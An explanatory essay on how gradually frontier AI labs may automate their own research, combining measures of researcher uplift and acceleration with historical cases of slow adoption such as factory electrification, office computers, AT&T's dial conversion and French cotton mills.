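# How gradually will AI labs automate their own research?

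## What automating AI research means, and how to tell gradual from abrupt

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. A company makes one by using a large cluster of computers to adjust the settings of a vast mathematical function until it predicts text well (pretraining), then adjusting them further until it follows instructions and solves problems (post-training). AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building these models, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share of it, especially coding agents, which are programs that write, run and correct code over many steps with little or no human input.

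Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from suggesting a hypothesis to running whole teams of artificial researchers, so the term covers labs that have barely begun automating as well as labs that have finished. OpenAI places itself between the two. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

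The pace of the handover matters because safety researchers need time to find the faults in one generation of models before labs build the next, and Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research. Governments also need time, since they already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

### From an idea to a better model

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, breaks AI R&D down into more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by the tasks they involve. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to show which parts of the job AI has taken over. For example, it opens with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list is much more detailed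 and has six phases, which one imaginary improvement can illustrate.

OpenAI now sorts its own agents' work into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It points out that a failure in any phase can hold up the rest. For example, suppose a team has found a new post-training recipe that works on a small model. Somebody must decide whether to use the computing power needed to try it on a large one. A researcher then designs the experiment, choosing which versions to compare and what result would count as a success. Next, the team builds what the experiment needs, mainly code and a dataset. During the training run, somebody has to watch for problems and fix them. When the run ends, the team analyses the results to see whether the gain is real or a quirk of one test. Finally, a researcher communicates the outcome, for example in a short memo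 of the main findings, and the next decision is based on that memo.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the staff's judgement, and they describe research as people do it now. An AI system doing research might not need memos, and if AI systems come to make progress in ways unlike human research, a list of human tasks will not capture that progress.

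### Automation share, researcher uplift and acceleration

People discussing automated research often conflate three quantities that can differ widely. Automation share is the fraction of AI R&D work that AI does, with work weighted by the human time it used to take. Researcher uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI models improve than they did in an earlier reference period.

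Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten working days. AI now does eight days' worth of it (the coding, the monitoring and the plotting of results), and the researcher still spends two days choosing the question and judging the answer. The automation share is 80 per cent. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes a quarter of the eight days it replaced, that adds two days of human time. The project now needs four days of human time instead of ten, so the uplift is 2.5.

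The models do not improve 2.5 times as fast, because ideas need testing and tests need computing power, or compute for short. Labour and compute limit each other, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains: researchers who lack compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, while compute is of no use without ideas to test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has put rough numbers on this. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a comment on Anthropic's claims for its Mythos model, the speed of algorithmic research grows as labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and bigger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge, for the other third. With compute unchanged and an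 uplift of U, this gives

acceleration = 2/3 × U^0.55 + 1/3

With an uplift of 2.5, AI does four fifths of the work and the models improve about 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt finds any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean a speed-up of between 1.2 and 1.6 times.

Anthropic's own figures show the same shrinkage. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked what this implies if researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps them with nothing else. Under those assumptions, a standard production function gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, which Greenblatt's exponent converts to a 1.77-fold increase in the speed of research. The uplift could be lower, because AI may write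 wordier code than people do and researchers now have agents build conveniences that nobody would have written by hand, or higher, because AI surely helps with some work other than code. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

Uplift is easy to overstate, because a researcher who finishes twice as many tasks has not doubled the value of their work if half of those tasks were hardly worth doing. A survey by METR (2026) therefore asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. Redwood Research also distinguishes making every employee faster from hiring more employees of the same kind, which is worth much less. If uplift means faster employees, a tenfold uplift would let each researcher fit ten working days into every calendar day.

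The uplift to researchers can also be estimated from how fast models improve. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from a finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast over the preceding year as in the year before that. Part of that advance comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must have improved at more than twice the old rate, and Cotra assumes a factor of two to three. If experiment compute matters about as much as labour, the uplift has to be roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more uplift every month. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, though this figure is very uncertain. The weak point of the argument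 is its treatment of compute. Tadepalli objects that a lab whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute, in which case a smaller uplift would explain the same acceleration.

### Measuring gradual and abrupt

Measuring acceleration requires a metric and a reference period. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, measured progress by effective compute, meaning how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. A model with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold gain. The survey defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period, before 2029, in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This definition is precise enough to test, but it doesn't distinguish a change of pace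 that took two years from one that took two months. Cotra reports that Anthropic calls acceleration "dramatic" when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

Whether automation is gradual or abrupt depends on how long it takes. Measured by share, the interval runs from the point where AI does half of AI R&D to the point where it does 95 per cent. Measured by pace, it runs from a twofold acceleration, when a year's progress takes six months, to a tenfold one, when it takes about five weeks. An interval of three years or more counts as gradual, one of a year or less counts as abrupt, and anything in between is a grey zone. These cut-offs are a convention, chosen because institutions need years to respond.

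A handover can be gradual in AI's share of the work but abrupt in the pace of research. Suppose AI's share of the ten-day project rises steadily from half to all of the work over five years, while instructing the AI and checking its work still take a quarter of the old time. With experiment compute held fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives the following results.

| Work that AI does | Human time per project | Researcher uplift | Acceleration |
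|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6¼ days | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 4 days | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100%, checking as before | 2½ days | 4 | 1.8 |
| 100%, almost no checking | about 40 minutes | 130 | 10 |

After five years AI does every research task, but models still improve less than twice as fast as they once did because a researcher still spends two and a half days on each project giving instructions and reviewing results. If agents then became reliable enough within a few months to cut that time to 40 minutes, the pace of improvement would rise from less than twice the old rate to ten times it. That would be a step from 4 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale, but it would not appear on a chart of the share of work automated.

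The bottom row is less reliable than the others. Greenblatt offers the formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and the uplift needed for a tenfold acceleration is very sensitive to the exponent. It is about 46 if the exponent is 0.7 and more than 7,000 if it is 0.3. If the exponent is towards the lower end of that range, a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the pace no matter how little the researchers had to check. AI could then take over nearly all the work within a year, which would be abrupt when measured by its share of the work, while the models improved only somewhat faster than before.

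Checking might also take much less than a quarter of the old time from the start. If it took no time, AI would double the pace once it did 81 per cent of the work and people did the rest. METR (2026) made a related criticism of an Anthropic risk report, saying its argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

### What kind of invention AI is

How long a technology takes to show its effects depends partly on what kind of technology it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. The first, which includes the light bulb, raises productivity once. Better light made workplaces safer and workers more productive, so growth was faster while the bulb spread. Once every workplace had one, growth returned to its old rate, but productivity stayed at its new, higher level.

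The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy adopts, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. A factory that replaced its driving belts with a dynamo, wires and motors usually saved energy straight away. It could also arrange its machines more freely, and firms designed less centralised factories to take advantage of this. Such redesign takes money and time. It is an example of what economists call complementary investment, which is spending on the new layouts, skills, software and procedures without which a new technology yields little.

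The compound microscope is an example of an "invention of a method of invention" because it made research more efficient. An invention that makes other inventions easier to find can raise the growth rate of output for a long time, whereas the light bulb raised only its level.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces content such as text, code and images, belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope. Its use is spreading, it has led to new products and ways of working, and the underlying models keep improving. It also helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise. In mid-2025 much of the evidence was indirect, drawn from patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics of users' queries, along with field tests of single tasks such as programming and customer service. A McKinsey survey they cite found that 80 per cent of firms using generative AI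 saw no tangible effect on their earnings. The economists add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

An AI lab is an unusual case for this scheme because coding agents help the people who build them, whereas microscopes helped biologists much more than lens makers. Each better model can therefore speed up work on its successor. Chan and colleagues describe this feedback loop and two things that could weaken it, a shortage of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing ways of working. Factories had a similar difficulty when they adopted electric power, but without the feedback loop.

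## How long electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and it probably first drove machinery in an American factory the following year. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories did in the four decades between, based on reports by engineers and manufacturers of the time.

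### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned all the machinery. Metal rods about three inches thick, called line shafts, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried their motion to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the factory stopped if the engine failed.

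The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts, belts and machines where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors sat in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but that power still reached the looms through shafts and belts.

In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops, and could shut down one workshop while the others ran. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, but this reduced total costs only slightly, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of the goods.

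The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a firm could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that manufacturers often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that new factories could also be single-storey and lightly built, because the walls no longer had to hold up the shafting.

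Although engineers knew all this by about 1900, unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers still built most machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted 30 per cent of their range to unit drive. Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, and only by 1919 did utilities supply more than half. Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing:

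| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Factories made 64 per cent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 per cent fewer hours of work, and their output per hour rose by 72 per cent. It had risen by 47 per cent in the thirty years before 1919. Output per unit of capital also rose, after falling for decades. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital together. David and Wright estimate that in manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Its growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

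### Why factories waited

The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Its main claim, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that factories electrified slowly because of "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built around steam and water. A firm with a working steam engine and a building full of shafts would have had to scrap both to get the full benefit of electricity. It also took time to work out new designs for each kind of factory and to train enough architects and engineers in them.

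The real price of power from utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start. David and Wright also credit higher wages and the spread of Ford's methods. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a new reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Ford had been open about how its assembly line worked, and other manufacturers copied it.

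### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Intel had released its first microprocessor in 1971, and American offices were full of computers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

David answered that it was still early. Intel's first memory chips were about as old in 1990 as Edison's light bulb was in 1900. In 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Computers were at a similar stage. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and office machines supplied no more than 1.5 per cent of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1979, but 13.8 per cent in 1990 and 18.4 per cent in 1992.

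Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then roughly twice as fast over the next decade before slowing again. David's forecast looked right, though part of the acceleration had little to do with reorganised offices. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that most of the acceleration came from making durable goods, above all computers, which were getting better and cheaper very fast. Later research found gains in industries that mainly used computers rather than made them, including retail and wholesale trade.

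Data on individual firms give better evidence that reorganisation mattered. In a 2002 study of about 300 large American companies, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt combined records of each firm's computers and output from 1987 to 1994 with a survey of how it organised work, such as whether it used teams and let employees decide how to do their jobs. Computers were associated with larger productivity gains in firms that had also decentralised work and hired more skilled people. Firms that bought computers but kept their old procedures gained less, much like factories that put a motor on their old line shaft. The study's weakness is that well-managed firms may do everything better, including buying computers and organising teams.

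### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also fall while firms reorganise around a new technology, then climb above its old level. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. The dip occurs because national accounts record a new machine as investment but mostly leave out the complementary investment in reorganisation. They count the labour spent on reorganising as an input, but mostly don't count what it produces as output.

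Consider a firm with 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For three years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. From the fourth year all ten are back in production, and the new methods raise the firm's output by 10 per cent.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Output if reorganisation counts as investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
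| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Because the firm employs 100 workers throughout, its accounts show productivity falling by 10 per cent and then jumping by 22 per cent in the fourth year. But the firm was just as productive in the first three years as before, since a tenth of its staff were building something useful, and the real jump was 10 per cent. The accounts also count the extra ten units a year as pure efficiency, although they are the return on thirty worker-years of earlier work. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. By the end of the sixth year, the firm's total recorded output has caught up with what it would have made without the change.

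Averaging across a whole economy smooths out each firm's dip and jump. Suppose firms fall into ten equal groups, and one group starts its reorganisation each year. Average recorded output falls to 3 per cent below its starting level in the third year, returns to that level in the sixth, and reaches the full gain of 10 per cent only in the thirteenth. The technology would look slow in the national figures, even though each firm prepared for three years and then changed from one year to the next.

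In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of the error for computers. If the accounts had included the unrecorded investment that went with hardware and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official figure. The estimate depends on inferring that investment from firms' stock-market value, since nobody observes it directly. People can also easily use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing technology. A firm that spends three years on a useless reorganisation has the same dip as the firm in the example, so low productivity doesn't suggest a coming rise without separate evidence that firms are building something valuable.

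### How adoption lags have shortened

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and historians chose them, like AT&T's long automation of its telephone exchanges, partly because they were slow and important. Quick successes have no delay to explain, and few people write about inventions that failed. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* cites a survey by the economic historian Alexander Field of eleven lists of general-purpose technologies, in which only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on every list. Steam took more than a century and a half to come into general use, so its effect on growth is hard to separate from the effects of other inventions in that period.

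Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated each technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was 45 years, ranging from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than ten years for the internet. Newer technologies had arrived sooner throughout the period, so the trend began long before computers.

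Adoption lags do not show that firms now reorganise faster, because a lag ends when a country starts using a technology. The United States started using electricity almost at once, and the forty years of trouble with shafts and belts came afterwards. The 45-year average lag also includes many poor countries that were far from where the inventions were made. Technologies can still spread slowly after they arrive. Electric lighting and the family computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Comin and Hobijn's sample also has some selection bias, since it consists of technologies that eventually spread widely.

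For a firm, the important delay is the reorganisation lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and the firm having rearranged its work to profit from it. Its length depends heavily on when the technology counts as usable. The productivity surge of the 1920s came about forty years after Edison first sold power, but closer to ten years after cheap power from utilities and machines designed for motors became available. Similarly, the computer-driven gains of the late 1990s came a quarter of a century after the microprocessor but only a few years after the World Wide Web, which Pethokoukis counts among the further inventions that the computer needed.

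### Quick gains in individual factories

Recent research suggests that much of the delay came before a factory electrified and relatively little after it. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. It compared industries that used a lot of energy with ones that used little, in places near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Energy-intensive industries near the plants had the most to gain from electricity, for reasons that predated it. The study found that the gains in output per worker were "rapid and long-lasting", contrary to the usual account, and that firms soon reorganised too.

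Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of the state's mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to mills that did not. Damron compared each mill with itself over time, so lasting differences between mills cannot explain the result, although a change of management at the same time as electrification could. Productive mills were no quicker to electrify than unproductive ones.

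The mill records also support David's point about old equipment. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain did not come from extra machines or power, so Damron infers that better layout was probably responsible, though the records do not describe how the mills arranged their machines.

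Many mills waited to switch even though switching paid well. Small mills were slower to switch, presumably because the fixed cost was harder for them to bear. Water-powered mills, which already had cheap power, switched later than steam-powered ones. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those farther away. Companies with more capital were also more likely to electrify.

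New mills had no old equipment to protect, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electricity. Of the 136 that entered the business after 1919, only nineteen did not use it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Regions differed for the same reason. In 1929 cotton mills got 77 per cent of their power from purchased electricity in North Carolina, where the industry was young, and 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where it was old.

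Many factories changed abruptly, but the national figures rose slowly because thousands of factories switched to electric motors at different times, many of them when they were rebuilt or replaced. A mill that opened with electric motors in 1920 did not have to convert from an older system.

### Whether electricity caused the surge

The factory gains also look too small to support David's account of the rise in productivity. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of the capacity for driving machinery rose by 25 percentage points. If each factory that switched had gained 10 per cent, as the cotton mills did, output per hour would have risen by about 2.5 per cent, but it actually rose by 72 per cent. Other industries gained more than cotton. Among 1,140 plants that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, electrification was associated with about 25 per cent more output per worker, but even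 a gain of that size would have added only about 6 per cent.

This rough sum leaves out factories that already had electricity and moved from group to unit drive in the 1920s, where David and Devine would expect much of the gain. It also leaves much of the growth unexplained, which higher wages, assembly lines and other inventions could help account for. Studies that divide growth among its causes, including David's own, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing total factor productivity to electrification.

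Ristuccia and Solomou make a broader objection, based on electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In the early 1920s the other four countries were roughly where the United States had been in 1907. If electricity raised productivity only after a long delay, their productivity should have surged much later than America's. But British productivity growth picked up in the 1920s, as America's did. Japanese growth sped up somewhat between the wars. French growth was fast in the 1920s and then stalled, and German growth showed no clear acceleration, although electricity was spreading in all these countries.

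They also looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Growth in electricity use per worker was only weakly correlated with growth in output per worker (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Five years is a short time to test a theory about slow reorganisation, and the Depression disrupted every industry differently. Still, if a strong correlation supports David's theory and a weak one only means that the gains have yet to arrive, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

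David and Wright read the British record differently. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 and 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, and every group of industries came to need less capital for each unit of output. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and electrified quickly, which they attribute to British firms being able to copy methods that American firms had spent decades working out. They say that by the late 1930s electric power was as widespread in British factories as in American ones. Ristuccia and Solomou reply that British factories used far less of it per worker. Both claims can be true if most British factories had electricity but used it sparingly.

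Other critics accepted the history of electricity but denied that computers were much like electricity. David answered them with further evidence in a later paper. He also argued that three rival explanations of Solow's paradox were compatible: statisticians had mismeasured output, people had expected too much too soon, and firms needed time and unrecorded investment to use computers well. He reasoned that a long transition to a new general-purpose technology would tend to produce all three.

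David was more cautious about forecasting. The spread of computers in the 1980s closely matched that of electric motors between 1899 and 1914, but David and Wright warn that this may be a coincidence. In their view, the history of electricity was a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but it could not show that productivity was bound to surge or how fast computers would spread, because both depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

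## Firms that automated slowly although the machines worked

National figures on electrification mix the decisions of thousands of firms. The American telephone network is a simpler case because one company, AT&T, ran most of it, made its own equipment and kept records of why it waited. Almon Strowger invented a machine to connect telephone calls in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It completed the change to dial service in June 1978, when it replaced the local operators on Santa Catalina Island in California.

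In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why this took almost ninety years. AT&T had plenty of capital and a large wage bill to cut. By the 1920s it was the biggest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were telephone operators.

### What telephone operators did

When a customer wanted to make a call, a lamp lit on a switchboard at the local exchange, and an operator at an "A" board asked whom the customer wanted to reach. In a large city she usually passed the call to a second operator at a "B" board, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers, or helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line.

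The "A" operator also timed each call, wrote the ticket the company used to bill the customer, and helped callers who did not know how to reach the person they wanted. Strowger's machine only connected calls, so AT&T needed new ways to do the rest of her work before it could replace her.

### What AT&T had to redesign

Telephone numbers were one obstacle. In a city with several exchanges, a customer asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. An operator understood this, but a rotary dial had only ten positions, all digits. AT&T assigned letters to the digits on the dial so that callers could dial three characters for the exchange and then the four digits. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without this change.

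Every customer also needed a new telephone and directory, and some exchanges needed new buildings. Engineers had to design switchboards that could pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges, since a large city could not convert all its exchanges on the same day. AT&T taught people to dial through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations, and some customers resented having to do the operator's work. Managers of its regional companies doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money, and head office had to persuade them. Automation replaced wages with spending on equipment, so the company needed new cost accounts. Regulators had to approve any change in its prices.

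Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such links can stop a firm from automating a task even when a machine does it more cheaply. In the model, one central task, such as connecting calls, is part of every other activity, such as billing. The firm can do the central task by hand or by machine, and has the same choice for the task specific to each activity. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (how many of its two tasks are automated) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

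Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the saving from doing them the same way, whether by hand or by machine. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Only the central task | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.65 |

Automating only the central task raises costs by 6 per cent, because the machine does not fit the work around it. Automating everything cuts costs by 24 per cent, but the firm has to buy new equipment for every activity. When β is more than half of α, partial automation is unprofitable. The firm therefore automates nothing until the machines are good or cheap enough, or its market is large enough, to justify automating every activity at once.

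The model shows that such a delay is possible, but Feigenbaum and Gross do not measure β for telephones. They infer that it mattered from the number of changes in AT&T's records and from what happened to its workforce. Because no complete list of conversions existed, they searched 26,000 newspaper pages and a company list, and found 688 cities that had begun dial service by April 1940. They matched these cities to individual census records from 1910 to 1940.

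Feigenbaum and Gross's main estimates cover 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 got dial service before the 1940 census. Most of these cities had a single exchange, so everyone switched at once. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each city's telephone workforce after it switched with the change over the same years in cities that had not switched. They also allowed for differences between states and between large and small cities.

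Dial service reduced the number of operators by about 36 per cent, whereas AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer. (Feigenbaum and Gross describe the reduction as nearly half, but they estimate a fall of 0.44 in the natural logarithm, which converts to 36 per cent.) Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The operators who stayed were older on average. Exchanges also employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians.

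These estimates are good evidence that automating one task changed many other jobs, but they cannot show how long the preparations took, because the census counts workers only once a decade. AT&T also had a simpler reason to delay for the first thirty years, since automatic equipment neither saved it much money nor gave better service than operators did in trials in the early 1900s. The machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T recommended them for large cities in 1917. It is hard to say how much sooner it would have switched if connecting calls had been a separate task.

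A handful of AT&T's competitors, the independent telephone companies, adopted Strowger's system before AT&T did, especially in small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. In 1904 AT&T's engineers studied independent installations in Chicago, Dayton and several other cities. Thousands of independents had entered the business only after Bell's patents expired in 1894, so they presumably had less to convert, like the new cotton mills that opened with electric motors.

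Many useful inventions need no such redesign. Farmers quickly adopted hybrid maize where it suited local conditions, because they had to change little else. But when the US tax agency began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

### Why large cities went first

Dial service reached 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Converting the rest took almost four more decades, although AT&T now had a standard procedure for converting an exchange. The Depression and wartime limits on copper each delayed the work, but only for a few years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining delay to the small size of the places that still had manual exchanges.

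With N telephones there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 500 telephones has about 125,000, while a city with 50,000 telephones has about 1.25 billion, or ten thousand times as many. The city's operators also had to know more exchange names and reach more of the switchboard. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, so does the saving from automation. A machine that easily paid for itself in Chicago could then lose money in a small town until the equipment improved or the town grew.

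The order in which cities switched fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 79 per cent of the next fifty, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, so a large part of the network consisted of small exchanges.

The evidence that size mattered is much stronger than the evidence for the formula. A fixed cost for each exchange would also have made large cities switch first, even if manual service cost the same per call everywhere. The industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had automated anything. That figure should have risen if manual service became as much more expensive with network size as the formula implies, although costs could have risen in the biggest cities while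 the national average fell. The rural independents that bought Strowger's system early are also an exception to the pattern of small exchanges automating later.

AT&T's managers also complained that they could not find enough operators. One warned in 1930 that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner, so general labour shortages do not explain which cities went first. Regulation probably did not cause the delay either, because state regulators set AT&T's prices to allow it a return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines.

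Lack of competition is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross note that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. AT&T was therefore not unusually slow, but state postal services ran both networks and had no more competition than AT&T did. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have made automation less profitable by dividing each city's customers among several firms.

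In most cities, AT&T prepared for months, and then everyone began dialling on the same day. The national share rose slowly because the company converted its exchanges one after another over 59 years, much as factories had switched to electric motors at different times.

### Learning to run a cotton mill

AT&T could work out how to convert one exchange and then use the same method in hundreds of cities, but the first French cotton manufacturers had no head office to work out a method for them. Until the late eighteenth century, people spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. British inventors then built machines that spun many threads at once, and the earliest tripled output per worker. The machines usually ran on water power, and their owners wanted to supervise the workers, so spinning moved into mills. French firms could buy the machines from French makers, but nobody had yet worked out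 the best way to organise a mill.

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compared government surveys of 340 French cotton mills in 1806 and 528 in 1840. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as a mill at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Average output per worker more than doubled, mainly because the least productive mills had disappeared. The best mills of 1840 were only moderately more productive than the best of 1806.

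Metalworks and paper mills also adopted new British technology in this period, but they had worked in central plants for centuries and could fit most of the new equipment into existing buildings. If new machines always produced a long tail of bad plants at first, these industries should have had one too.

| Industry | Yearly growth in output per worker, 10th percentile | Yearly growth, 90th percentile | Plants that survived to 1840 |
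|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, from 1806 | 3.9% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Metalworking, from 1811 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Paper, from 1794 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 12% |

In metalworking and paper, good and bad plants improved together, but in cotton, new mills replaced nearly all the old ones. The cotton mills that closed had been much less productive than those that survived. Their buildings often went out of use too. Among places with a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13 per cent still had one in 1840.

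A mill's owner needed a building wide enough for one worker to tend two spinning machines placed back to back. The same building had to carry power to every floor, withstand the vibration, let in daylight and limit the risk of fire from cotton dust. Floor plans of 59 French mills show that early designs varied widely. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from square to about ten times as long as they were wide. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as they were wide. Records of large and successful mills were more likely to survive, so early designs probably varied even more than these plans show.

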